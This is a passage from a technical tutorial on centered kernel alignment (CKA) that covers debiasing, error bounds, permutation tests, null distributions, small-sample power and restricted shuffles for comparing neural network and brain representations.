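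The two corrections also have different targets. Kang and colleagues estimate what CKA would be with all the neurons but the same stimuli, so the plug-in estimate's upward bias from few stimuli remains. Their method needs a power-law assumption that Chun and colleagues' method does not, but it shows which directions a recording can resolve, and those directions usually dominate CKA. With 200 stimuli, a power law with the ranking example's exponent of 1.2 has an effective dimension of only about 11. By Chun and colleagues' formula, recording 30 neurons would then reduce a perfect match with a fully recorded model to about 0.87, a smaller loss than most in the table above.

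### Error bounds for centered kernel distance

Removing bias does not show how many neurons and stimuli an experiment needs. Xiong and colleagues answer that question for the squared centered kernel distance, the unnormalized relative of CKA introduced in the previous section. They estimate it with the neuron-corrected HSIC for each system and the ordinary unbiased HSIC between the systems. With n stimuli, Q_a and Q_b neurons, and

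ε = 1/n + 1/Q_a + 1/Q_b,

they proved that the variance of the estimate is less than

C · (D²·ε + ε²),

where D² is the true squared distance. The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. It has a fixed ceiling if, for example, all responses lie between 0 and 1.

The rate does not depend on the dimension of the stimulus space, so natural images do not necessarily require more data than simple patterns. The bound also shrinks faster when the two systems are similar, because D² is then small and only ε² remains.

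Because of the sum in ε, it helps to balance the numbers of stimuli and neurons. With 10,000 stimuli and 50 neurons per system, ε is 0.040. With 100 stimuli and 100 neurons per system, it is 0.030, from only 2% as many measurements. Xiong and colleagues checked the pattern in random networks, trained image classifiers and the recordings from V1, V4 and IT. They also mapped ten systems together: the three regions in each of two monkeys, and four networks. The distances between systems were ranked about as well, or better, with roughly equal numbers of stimuli and neurons than with ten times as much data on only one of the two.

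The bound gives a rate but not an error bar, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest valid constant. For error bars, they recommend bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples both the stimuli and the neurons and recomputes the distance. They warn that bootstrapping becomes unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero.

These results do not carry over directly to CKA. The proof relies on the squared distance being an average over groups of different stimuli and neurons, and CKA is a ratio of such averages. Xiong and colleagues derived a similar bound for HSIC, but it limits the absolute error, while the error in CKA depends on the error relative to the HSIC values in its denominator. For neurons with variance 1, the HSIC of a system with itself is 1/g, where g is the effective dimension. At g = 100 this is 0.01, so an absolute error of 0.005 would be half that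 value. The effective dimension therefore still affects how much data is needed to estimate CKA, and Xiong and colleagues leave a comparable analysis of CKA to future work.

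## The permutation test and the null distribution of CKA

Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated systems, but a single score can still be well above zero by chance. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the observed one. It repeatedly shuffles the order of one system's examples, recomputes CKA, and compares the observed score with the shuffled scores.

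### The null hypothesis and the procedure

The null hypothesis is that the pairing of rows carries no information, so row i of X is no more related to row i of Y than to any other row of Y. Formally, this is exchangeability, which means that reordering the rows of Y leaves the joint distribution of (X, Y) unchanged. Gröger and colleagues assume only this in their test. Exchangeability holds when a researcher draws the examples independently and the two systems respond independently of each other. It can fail for the frames of a film, because neighboring frames resemble each other in both systems even if the systems are otherwise unrelated. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped examples need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping.

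The letter K already stands for a Gram matrix, so R denotes the number of shuffles. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the data as recorded.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order, with every order equally likely, leave X alone and compute the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are R shuffled scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as large as s. If there are b of them, report p = (1 + b)/(R + 1).

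With very few examples, a program can compute the score for every order instead of sampling orders at random. In the four-input example from the first section, 16 of the 24 orders, including the original, give the observed score and the other 8 give a lower one, so the p-value is 16/24, or 0.67.

### Why the test controls false positives

A test controls false positives at level α, such as 0.05, if it gives p ≤ α with probability at most α whenever the null hypothesis is true. The proof is short:

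1. Let σ be a random order of the rows, with every order equally likely. Under the null hypothesis, applying σ to Y before the test changes none of the probabilities, so the false-positive rate can be worked out as if this had happened.
2. The observed score now comes from the order σ, and each shuffled score comes from σ followed by a further random shuffle. A uniformly random shuffle after any fixed order gives a uniformly random order. The R + 1 orders are therefore independent and equally random.
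3. Given the data, the R + 1 scores are then interchangeable, and the observed score is no more likely than any other to be among the highest.
4. Let j be the largest whole number that does not exceed α(R + 1). The test gives p ≤ α only if at most j of the R + 1 scores, counting the observed one, are as large as the observed one. No more than j scores can meet this condition, so the probability is at most j/(R + 1), which is at most α.

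The argument holds for any number of examples or features, any kernel and any formula for the score. Ties between scores only make the p-value larger.

Step 2 depends on which shuffles the researcher allows. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, showed that the allowed shuffles should form a group, meaning that the set includes the original order, a shuffle that undoes each shuffle, and the result of doing any two in a row. The set of all shuffles is a group. A researcher might prefer to allow only shuffles that move every example, so that no true pair survives. These do not form a group, because doing two in a row can put an example back in its place. The guarantee therefore does not apply to them.

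### The added one

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the observed score as one of the possible orders. Many programs leave it out and report b/R, which is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many shuffles would give. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this estimate is unsafe. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to R, so b/R is at most α with probability

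(⌊Rα⌋ + 1)/(R + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down. At the 5% level the false-positive rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000.

The error is much worse at strict thresholds. Under the null hypothesis, b/R is zero with probability 1/(R + 1), and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. A heatmap comparing 100 layers of one network with 100 layers of another has 10,000 cells, and with 999 shuffles about ten of them would have a p-value of zero if the networks were unrelated.

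With the added one, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(R + 1). The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, sets a threshold of 0.000005 for the heatmap, so each cell needs at least 199,999 shuffles to reach it. A single comparison needs far fewer shuffles. The test is valid for any R, but a small R makes the p-value vary more from one random draw to another. If the p-value from all orders is 0.05, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and about 0.002 with 10,000.

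### The cost of a shuffle

Shuffling the rows of Y only rearranges the entries of the Gram matrix L, so a program can compute L from the features once. Centering and U-centering treat all examples alike, so the program can also apply them once, before any shuffling. The denominator of CKA is the same for every order.

To compute each shuffled score, we therefore only need to multiply each A_ij by the entry of B for the reordered pair and sum the products. Because the matrices are symmetric, this takes about 500,000 multiplications for 1,000 examples, or 5 billion for 10,000 shuffles. For a layer with 4,096 features, recomputing the Gram matrix in every shuffle would multiply the work by about 4,000.

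Shuffling doesn't change CKA's denominator, so HSIC and CKA rank the shuffles identically and give the same p-value. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (Shen, Panda and Vogelstein, 2019) makes the same point about distance covariance and distance correlation.

### Plug-in and debiased p-values

The permutation test is valid for plug-in CKA too, because the shuffled scores have the same upward bias as the observed one. Two unrelated wide layers can score 0.99, but their shuffled versions will score about the same. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations of unrelated data, with 200 shuffles per test, the false-positive rate never exceeded 5%.

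The two versions of CKA can nevertheless give different p-values. Unbiased HSIC subtracts the average over all orders and also a norm term, which is large when the same examples lie far from the mean in both systems. Only the norm term can make the two versions rank the orders differently. If all examples in either system are equally far from the mean, as in the first system of the four-input example, the norm term is zero for every order and the p-values are identical.

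The p-values are also close when the features are independent and Gaussian, because the examples' distances from the mean then vary little. With 100 examples, the norm term raises the standard deviation of the shuffled plug-in scores by only about 1%. But some images can activate a whole layer more strongly than others, and then the choice of score affects the p-values more.

Suppose that each system has 1,000 independent features and that half of the 100 examples produce three times as much squared activity as the rest. If the same examples are strong in both systems but the patterns of activity are otherwise unrelated, the plug-in score is about 0.93. The shuffled scores average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the plug-in test gives the smallest possible p-value. Population CKA is zero, and debiased CKA averages about zero. The plug-in test correctly detects that the pairing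 carries information about which examples are strong, but this does not show that the two systems agree on which examples resemble each other. The debiased test is affected much less, but it still rejects about 9% of the time at the 5% level, because shared strength makes the spread of the debiased score about 25% wider than that of its shuffled versions.

Suppose instead that the strong examples in one system are unrelated to those in the other, but population CKA is 0.1. Debiased CKA is about 0.1, which is seven standard deviations above the average of its shuffled versions. The plug-in score is on average only 0.4 standard deviations above the average of its own shuffled versions, because the norm term varies so much from one shuffle to the next. Shen and colleagues found that permutation tests with and without bias correction had almost the same power (the chance of detecting a real relation),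 but they used one-dimensional data, where self-pairs are a small part of the score. For wide layers, the debiased score is better for testing whether two systems share a geometry.

### Mean and variance under shuffling

Over all orders of the examples, debiased CKA has

mean 0 and variance 2/(n(n - 3)).

Shi and colleagues proved that this holds whenever there are at least four examples and the score is defined. The variance depends only on the number of examples, not on the kernel, the width or the effective dimension. For plug-in CKA, both the mean and the variance depend on the data.

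The formula follows from the geometry of U-centered matrices. A symmetric matrix with a zero diagonal has n(n - 1)/2 free entries. Each of the n rows of a U-centered matrix must also sum to zero, which leaves n(n - 3)/2 dimensions. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in this space, and shuffling changes the direction of one of them.

A vector pointing in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed vector, because its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average. Setting d = n(n - 3)/2 gives the variance above.

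Shuffling cannot reach every direction because there are only n! orders. The formula for the average squared cosine is still exact because the space has no smaller nonzero subspace that every reordering maps to itself. If the average were larger in some directions than in others, the directions where it was largest would form such a subspace. In the four-input example, the debiased score is 0.5 for 16 orders and -1 for eight, so its mean square is (16 × 0.25 + 8)/24 = 0.5, which matches the formula's value of 2/(4 × 1).

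The variance alone is enough for a rough test. In any distribution, at most a fraction 1/(1 + t²) of the values lie t or more standard deviations above the mean. A debiased score at least 4.36 standard deviations above zero is therefore significant at the 5% level for any data, provided the test uses all permutations. With 100 examples, this threshold is 0.063.

### The shape of the null distribution

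A more precise threshold requires the shape of the distribution, which does depend on the data. Shen and colleagues give its limit for many examples. If the systems are independent, n times the debiased score behaves like

Σ w_ij (z_ij² - 1),

where the z_ij are independent standard normal variables and the squares of the weights w_ij add up to 1. With a linear kernel, w_ij is proportional to the variance along principal direction i of the first system times the variance along direction j of the second.

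If each system has one feature, there is only one weight, and the distribution is that of a squared normal variable minus 1 (a centered chi-square distribution). It is strongly skewed, with many slightly negative scores and a few large positive ones. If many directions have similar variance, the sum has many small terms and its distribution approaches a normal distribution.

Skewness measures this asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution. If the systems have D1 and D2 directions of equal variance, the skewness of the limit is

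√( 8/(D1·D2) ).

The skewness of the null distribution is 2.8 when each system has one direction of variation and 0.28 when each has ten. It is also 0.28 when the first system has one direction and the second has 100, so one system with a high effective dimension is enough to make the distribution nearly normal. The number of features matters little by itself. If a single direction carries 90% of the variance in each of two layers with 4,096 features, the null distribution is almost as skewed as it is with one direction in each. Shen and colleagues checked the pattern by simulating 10,000 independent data sets of 100 examples. As they raised the number of features in each system from 1 to 10 to 100, the upper tail moved from the centered chi-square distribution toward the normal one.

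The table gives the smallest debiased score that is significant at the 5% level for these two extremes and under the bound that holds for any shape.

| Examples | Standard deviation | Normal shape | Centered chi-square shape | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| 720 | 0.0020 | 0.0032 | 0.0040 | 0.0086 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00023 | 0.00028 | 0.00062 |

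The shape of the null distribution has little effect at the 5% level but a large effect at stricter levels. A score five standard deviations above zero has a p-value of about 0.0000003 under a normal distribution and 0.0045 under a centered chi-square distribution.

Shuffling the individual entries above the diagonal of a Gram matrix, instead of whole examples, is an easy programming mistake that removes the skewness of the null distribution. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) warns that this is a different test with far more possible permutations. Applied to U-centered matrices, it gives a null distribution with nearly the right variance but a normal shape. For two unrelated systems with one feature each, a test at the 5% level would reject about 7% of the time, and a test at the 0.1% level about 2% of the time.

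### Approximations that avoid shuffling

With 1,000 examples, running 199,999 shuffles for each cell of the 10,000-cell heatmap would take about 10¹⁵ multiplications. Approximating the null distribution takes only one pass over the two matrices for each cell.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, fitted a gamma distribution to plug-in HSIC. A gamma distribution is a skewed curve that starts at zero and is fully determined by its mean and variance. They estimated both from the Gram matrices and set the threshold at the curve's 95th percentile. They tested the method with an RBF kernel on pairs of variables that were related but uncorrelated, using 128 to 2,048 examples and one, two or four dimensions per variable. The gamma fit performed identically to a test with 200 shuffles and was about 100 times faster.

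This evidence covers only narrow data, and the method can fail for wide layers. Gretton and colleagues estimate the mean under the null hypothesis with a formula that gives n/(n - 1) times the exact average over reorderings. The difference is harmless when the null distribution is broad. But with 100 examples and 1,000 independent features per system, the shuffled plug-in scores average about 0.91 with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The 1% overestimate is then about seven standard deviations, so the test would almost never detect a weak relation. Using the exact average, tr K · tr L/(n - 1) for the numerator of CKA, removes this error.

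Statisticians working with the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA, match exact moments instead. According to Josse and Holmes, Kazi-Aoual and colleagues (1995) derived the first moments over all reorderings, and Josse and colleagues (2008) set out the variance and skewness. The 2008 study compared several ways of turning these moments into p-values and favored the Pearson type III distribution, a gamma curve that can start at any point instead of only at zero, so it can fit a narrow distribution centered on 0.91 as well as a broad one near zero. The R package FactoMineR uses this approximation, while ade4 uses random shuffles.

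The moments are exact for the observed data at any n and any width, and they account for the norm term. By contrast, the 2008 study found the older large-sample tests for RV accurate only above about 300 examples. But three moments do not determine the far tail of a distribution, so a p-value of one in a million from this method is only a rough figure. For debiased CKA, the mean and variance are already known, so only the skewness remains to be computed.

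*Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) averages over random rotations of the examples instead of reorderings. This gives the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis from the eigenvalues of the two centered matrices alone. The paper then uses the skewness and kurtosis to correct the thresholds of a normal distribution. Eigenvalues do not show which examples lie far from the mean, so the method suits roughly Gaussian data better than data with a few extreme examples.

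Shen and colleagues propose the simplest approximation for debiased scores. It requires no fitting, and its p-value is the probability that a centered chi-square variable is at least n times the score. They proved that, at sufficiently small significance levels, this distribution has a heavier upper tail than every possible limit of the null distribution, so the test is conservative. They recommend it for at least 20 examples and levels of 5% or less. Although developed for distance correlation, the test also applies to kernels. With a linear kernel, it remains conservative but detects only relations that appear in covariances.

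Shen and colleagues also compared the chi-square test with a permutation test that used 500 shuffles. They applied both to measurements of 318 protein fragments in blood samples from 98 people, looking for fragments related to pancreatic cancer. The permutation test found 19 significant fragments in 150 seconds. The chi-square test took 0.32 seconds and agreed with the permutation test on 92% of the significant fragments and 98% of the others. An older test based on the normal distribution agreed on only 68% of the others, because it found many more fragments significant. In simulations, the older test's false-positive rate at the 5% level reached 7%.

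The chi-square test is too conservative when the effective dimension is high. At the 5% level, its false-positive rate can fall to about 2%, but it loses little power. It loses much more at stricter levels. At the heatmap's Bonferroni threshold of 0.000005, a cell needs a score of about 14 standard deviations under the chi-square test, compared with 4.4 under a normal null distribution. A researcher can still run the chi-square test first, accept the cells that pass, and run shuffles only for the rest.

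## Testing with few stimuli

Time limits may restrict a brain experiment to only ten or twenty stimuli. A permutation test of debiased CKA remains valid with so few, but it detects only strong similarity.

### Thresholds and power

The table applies the variance formula from the previous section, 2/(n(n - 3)), to small experiments. The thresholds are the lowest debiased scores that are significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last two columns give the power to detect a population CKA of 0.1.

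| Stimuli | Standard deviation | Threshold, normal shape | Threshold, centered chi-square shape | Power, many directions | Power, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 15% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 37% | 27% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.03 | over 99% | 90% |

The thresholds differ because the null distribution is skewed when one direction dominates both systems, which moves its 95th percentile from 1.64 to about 2.0 standard deviations above zero. Using the normal threshold for such data would give false positives about 7% of the time. Both columns are approximations, especially rough at ten stimuli, and shuffling the actual data makes them unnecessary.

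Suppose that two systems have many independent features and a population CKA of 0.1. With 20 stimuli, their debiased score averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.076, so only 37% of experiments reach the significance threshold of 0.126. Raising the power to 80% takes about 37 stimuli. If each system has a single feature, the test is almost the same as an ordinary test of correlation, and a CKA of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. With 20 stimuli, the test detects this correlation 27% of the time, and 80% power takes about 76 stimuli.

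Significant results from small experiments tend to be too large. In the first case, the scores that pass the threshold average about 0.18, almost twice the true value.

### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test that uses every order of n stimuli cannot give a p-value below 1/n!, because the observed order is one of the n! possibilities. The limit is 1/6 with three stimuli and 1/24, or 0.042, with four. With four stimuli, the result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the observed score is higher than all 23 others.

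With four stimuli, debiased CKA cannot reach a p-value of 1/24. The rows of a U-centered matrix sum to zero, so in a 4 by 4 matrix the entry for stimuli 1 and 2 must equal the entry for stimuli 3 and 4. The same holds for the other two ways of splitting the stimuli into pairs. Swapping the stimuli within both pairs of any split therefore leaves the matrix unchanged, so every score occurs for at least four of the 24 orders. The smallest possible p-value is 4/24, or 0.17. A debiased score needs at least five stimuli to be significant, and the smallest possible p-value is then 1/120.

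Simple representations raise the smallest possible p-value further. Suppose one system only distinguishes faces from houses, and the stimuli are three faces and three houses. There are ten ways to divide six stimuli into two groups of three, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1, even though six stimuli have 720 orders. With four faces and four houses, there are 35 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

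### Brain recordings with shuffled and random controls

A May 2024 study by Murphy and colleagues did the most to show how little plug-in CKA can reveal about brain data. It began with the random-matrix test described earlier, which compared a fixed matrix with others of up to 250,000 features. By the Gaussian formula, plug-in CKA should rise from 0.07 at 10 features to 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. Murphy and colleagues write that random data can drive plug-in CKA to its maximum, but this happens only if both matrices are wide. In their test, the fixed matrix caps the score at √0.5, or about 0.71.

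They then used THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. The functional MRI comparisons used one image from each of 720 categories, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) comparisons used one from each of 1,854. Each set included three participants. Two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, processed the same images. Murphy and colleagues chose CORnet-S because it had the best score on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. Its blocks are named after areas of the visual cortex.

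They compared every network layer with three versions of each brain recording: one with images and responses correctly paired, one with its rows shuffled, and one replaced by a matrix of independent random numbers of the same shape. They averaged the shuffled and random results over five draws per participant.

| Brain data | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, correct pairing | Slightly above the shuffled score | Small and positive |
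| fMRI, shuffled | Substantial | Near zero |
| MEG, correct pairing | Equal to the shuffled score | Near zero |
| MEG, shuffled | Substantial | Near zero |
| Random numbers | High | Near zero |

Without the shuffled control, the plug-in scores would have made both networks appear to resemble both kinds of recording. The plug-in scores also rose from early to late layers, whether or not the pairing was correct. Only debiased CKA reproduced an older finding that early visual regions match early network layers best and later regions match later layers.

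Murphy and colleagues also shuffled a growing share of the rows. The score between V1 and the first layers of ResNet18 fell gradually. The amount of shuffling made no difference for the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, where debiased CKA had shown no similarity even before shuffling. The decline in V1 should be roughly quadratic. If half the rows keep their correct partners, only a quarter of the image pairs are intact in both systems, so the debiased score should drop to about a quarter of its original value.

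Murphy and colleagues suggest that plug-in CKA responds partly to a general pattern typical of brain data. The random-pairing baseline supports a more specific explanation: independent random numbers score higher than real recordings because they have a higher effective dimension than correlated voxels. Murphy and colleagues also gave the random numbers each voxel's mean and standard deviation, but this did not change the result, presumably because the simulated voxels remained uncorrelated.

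Five shuffles can estimate the mean of the null distribution, but they cannot give a p-value below 1/6. This limit is less serious with 720 stimuli, because the null standard deviation of debiased CKA is then only 0.002, and a score as small as 0.01 would be five standard deviations above zero. The small fMRI scores are more likely to come from noise in the recordings than from having only 720 images, because debiased CKA has almost no bias at that sample size. Murphy and colleagues suspect the number of images, but they also expect that cleaner MEG data would reveal some similarity.

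### Later versions of the control

Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that a correction based on shuffling closely matches debiased CKA, which supports the recommendation to debias. However, Chun and colleagues had shown in 2025 that debiased scores are too low when a recording covers few neurons.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) repeated the shuffled control with language models. Three Pythia models of different sizes were trained to predict text while raising the CKA between one of their layers and fMRI responses to 627 sentences. The smallest model scored 0.10 when trained only to predict text and 0.34 when trained on both objectives. Replacing the fMRI responses with shuffled responses or random noise gave 0.31. Across the three models, these controls reached 83% to 92% of the score obtained with correctly paired responses, and correct pairing added only 0.03 to 0.07.

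That addition was consistent across training runs, but the small number of runs limited the strength of the evidence. For the two larger models, Rahbar had eight runs per condition and tested the differences by randomly flipping their signs. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/256, or about 0.0078.

Rahbar also compared the fMRI data, reduced to 128 dimensions, with a shuffled copy of itself. The score was 0.204, close to the ratio of dimensions to sentences (128/627), and he found the same pattern at three other sizes. He presents this as an empirical observation that may depend on how the variance is distributed. The random-pairing baseline confirms this dependence. For a shuffled copy, the baseline equals the effective dimension divided by n - 1, which is 128/626 = 0.204 if all 128 dimensions carry equal variance. For Gaussian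 noise with 128 features, the effective dimension is about 106 and the baseline is 0.186, the value Rahbar measured.

The small training batches probably explain why the shuffled targets worked so well. Each batch contained 16 sentences, far fewer than the target's 128 dimensions. If the target behaves like Gaussian data, a model that makes all 16 sentences equally dissimilar gets a plug-in score of about 0.94, whether the target is real or shuffled. Training would then have mostly rewarded the model for spreading the sentences apart.

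### Stimuli that are not independent

Shuffling stimuli freely requires them to be exchangeable. Common designs that use successive film frames, repeated presentations of one image, or several images from each category violate this assumption. Debiased CKA does not solve the problem, because it excludes self-pairs but keeps pairs of nearly identical stimuli, which behave much like self-pairs.

A set of 20 photographs shows five kinds of animal, with four photographs of each. Each of two wide systems responds the same way to all animals of one kind, and its patterns for different kinds are unrelated. Both Gram matrices then have large entries for pairs of photographs showing the same kind and entries near zero elsewhere, so debiased CKA is 1.

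Whether this score is misleading depends on the population. If the researcher cares only about these five kinds, the systems do agree about which photographs belong together. But suppose the same matrices come from a film, with four frames from each of five scenes. If the film has thousands of scenes, two randomly chosen frames almost never come from the same scene, and the systems share nothing about frames from different scenes. Population CKA is then close to zero, and the score of 1 only reflects the similarity of neighboring frames.

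A restricted permutation test preserves the dependence between stimuli while breaking the relation under test. One version shuffles stimuli only within their block, such as a category. Another shuffles whole blocks, such as scenes, and keeps the order within each. The table gives the p-value computed from all allowed orders in the example. In the last column, the four photographs of each kind show two individual animals, with two photographs of each, and both systems also distinguish the individuals.

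| Allowed shuffles | Number of orders | p-value, systems distinguish only kinds | p-value, systems also distinguish individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Within each kind | 8.0 million | 1 | 0.004 |
| Whole kinds | 120 | 1 | 1 |

Free shuffling gives a tiny p-value in both cases, so it cannot show whether the systems agree on anything beyond the five kinds. Shuffling within each kind keeps the kinds intact, so it tests only agreement about individual animals. Four photographs can form two pairs in three ways, so a random order keeps the correct pairs for one kind with probability 1/3. For all five kinds, the probability is 1/3⁵ = 1/243, the 0.004 in the table.

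Moving whole kinds tests whether the two systems have the same relations between kinds, such as dogs being more similar to wolves than to fish. Neither system contains such relations in this example, so every order gives a score of 1 and the p-value is 1. This is the correct test for the film. It gives no evidence of similarity between two systems that share only steady activity within each scene, whereas free shuffling would have given a false positive.

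The proof that the test controls false positives requires the allowed shuffles to form a group, and both kinds of restricted shuffle do. Moving whole blocks also requires blocks of equal length, and the number of blocks sets the smallest possible p-value. Four scenes have only 24 orders, however many frames each contains. Shuffling within blocks can also allow few orders. Five categories with two images each allow 2⁵ = 32, so the p-value cannot be below 0.031.

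Repeated presentations are the easiest case. A researcher can average the responses to each image and then shuffle the resulting rows, one per image, without restriction. Treating ten presentations of 20 images as 200 stimuli would lower the apparent null standard deviation from 0.077 to 0.007, even though the experiment has only 20 images.

The same counting error affects other statistics. In a separate experiment, Rahbar used 272 ordered pairs made from 17 languages to test whether an intervention on a language model had a weaker effect for pairs of languages that differed more. Shuffling the pairs gave a p-value of 0.0006, while shuffling the languages gave 0.155.

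### Sliding one recording along another

Slowly changing activity often has no clear block boundaries. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) therefore shifted one sequence relative to the other. They studied 14 models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Their data came from six people who watched ten episodes of a television series, and they divided the 10,800 seconds into 1,080 ten-second windows.

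Each shift moves all of one system's windows by the same number of places, wrapping those that pass the end around to the beginning. This breaks the match between the two systems but keeps each one's smooth change over time. Free shuffling destroys both, so it underestimates how high CKA can be between unrelated smooth recordings. With n windows there are only n shifts, including the original position, so the test can use all of them, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/n.

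Of 78 CKA scores comparing models from different families, 75 were significantly higher than the shifted scores at the 5% level. None could have passed a Bonferroni correction for 78 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.00064, because the smallest p-value the test could give was 1/1,080, or 0.00093. This limit is much more serious in short experiments. With 20 windows, a score must exceed all 19 shifted scores to reach a p-value of 0.05.

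Waehner and colleagues also measured how often FEMBA, one of the EEG model families, and the vision model DINOv2 agreed on the nearest neighbors of each window. Raw agreement grew with the size of the FEMBA model, but agreement after shifting grew at a similar rate, so the larger models had captured more of the smoothness that any two recordings of a film share. In their tests with the same measure, fMRI exceeded the shifted scores by much more than EEG did, which resembles the contrast between fMRI and MEG that Murphy and colleagues found.

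Circular shifts assume that the recording behaves in roughly the same way throughout. A steady drift over the session violates this assumption, and joining the end to the beginning creates an artificial jump. Very short shifts also leave similar moments nearly aligned, which makes the test conservative. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) similarly recommends misaligning stimulus and response when testing correlations between brain responses and features of continuous stimuli. It argues that every permutation procedure builds in assumptions about the null hypothesis.

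### More stimuli or more repeats

Scanner time limits the total number of presentations, so each repeat of a stimulus leaves room for one fewer new stimulus. Suppose that a network layer and a brain region both have many independent features and would have a CKA of 0.1 without noise. The noise in one presentation is independent across features and has three times the variance of the brain's response to the stimuli. Averaging r presentations of each stimulus divides the noise variance by r, so the debiased score averages 0.1/(1 + 3/r). The table shows four ways to divide 200 presentations.

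| Stimuli | Presentations of each | Average score | Null standard deviation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 97% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 87% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 62% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 26% |

Repeats raise the score, but they raise the threshold faster. In general, the average score divided by its null standard deviation is proportional to 1/(r + v), where r is the number of repeats and v is the noise variance relative to the signal. More repeats always reduce this ratio, but only slightly when the noise is much stronger than the signal.

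Xiong and colleagues reached a compatible result for centered kernel distance. If the noise is independent across neurons, one presentation per stimulus is enough for an unbiased estimate, and the noise does not change the rate at which the error shrinks. If neurons share noise, a second presentation may be worthwhile, because the estimator that removes the resulting bias needs two. Repeats also make sense when the set of stimuli is fixed or when the researcher needs to measure response reliability.

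### Nonsignificant results

Suppose 20 stimuli give a debiased score of 0.05. Under a normal null distribution, the p-value is about 0.26, which many papers would report as no similarity. But a population CKA of 0.17 would produce a score this low about 5% of the time, so the data are compatible with anything from 0 to roughly 0.17. With 20 stimuli, the test reaches 80% power only when population CKA is at least about 0.19, or 0.35 if each system has a single feature.

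Gröger and colleagues' calibrated score needs the same caution. It rescales a similarity so that 0 corresponds to the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and 1 to perfect similarity, and it sets anything below that percentile to 0. With 20 stimuli and a population CKA of 0.1, the score would be exactly 0 in at least about two thirds of experiments. Gröger and colleagues report that their test's power increases rapidly with signal strength, but their simulations used at least 128 examples.

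If V1 has a significant CKA score and another region does not, the two regions may still be equally similar to the network. Showing that they differ in similarity requires testing the difference between their scores.

A researcher who claims that similarity is absent should report the largest value the data cannot rule out. Rahbar did this when he tested whether training toward brain data improved the grammar of his language models. The smallest model gained 0.48 percentage points on a grammar benchmark, with a p-value of 0.36. He reported that the true effect probably lay between -0.4 and +1.4 points, rather than concluding that the training had no effect.

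## What a significant CKA does and does not show

A small p-value from a permutation test with free shuffling is evidence that the pairing of the examples carries information. Researchers usually want a stronger conclusion, that the two systems represent the inputs alike. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The examples are exchangeable, so the rejection does not come from neighboring film frames or other grouped stimuli.
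2. The similarity is large enough to matter as well as large enough to detect.
3. It comes from what the two systems do with the inputs, and not merely from the inputs themselves.
4. Most of the examples contribute to it.
5. It would also appear with other inputs of the same kind.

Restricted shuffles can protect the premise about exchangeability. The other four can fail even when the test works perfectly.

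### Significance and size

With n examples, the null standard deviation of debiased CKA is about √2/n, so a population CKA of c is about cn/√2 standard deviations above zero. A population CKA of 0.01 is 0.7 standard deviations above zero with 100 examples, 7 with 1,000 and 71 with 10,000. The p-value therefore depends as much on the number of examples as on the similarity.

With 10,000 examples, a debiased score of 0.001 has a p-value of about 0.0009 under the conservative chi-square test. In the shared-signal model used earlier, this score corresponds to a correlation of 0.03 between matching features, so each feature explains 0.1% of the variance of its counterpart in the other system. Few researchers would call two such systems similar, so a paper should report the debiased score next to the p-value.

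Gröger and colleagues describe their calibrated score as an effect size, but it also depends on the number of examples, because it is zero at the significance threshold, which changes with that number. If the debiased score is 0.30 and the null distribution is roughly normal, the calibrated score is 0.20 with 20 examples and 0.30 with 10,000.

### Similarity inherited from the images

Independence is a weak null hypothesis, because two networks that receive the same images are rarely independent. Suppose that two untrained networks each begin with a linear layer of p units, with independent random weights. The dot product of two images after such a layer is, on average, proportional to their dot product before it. Each layer's Gram matrix is therefore a noisy copy of the Gram matrix of the images. If the weights are Gaussian and the images have effective dimension D, the population CKA between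 the two layers is about

p / (p + D + 1).

Two networks with no weights or training in common can have a CKA of 0.98, given 512 units and an effective dimension of 10. The permutation test correctly rejects the null hypothesis of independence. Debiasing does not lower the score, because the similarity would remain with unlimited images.

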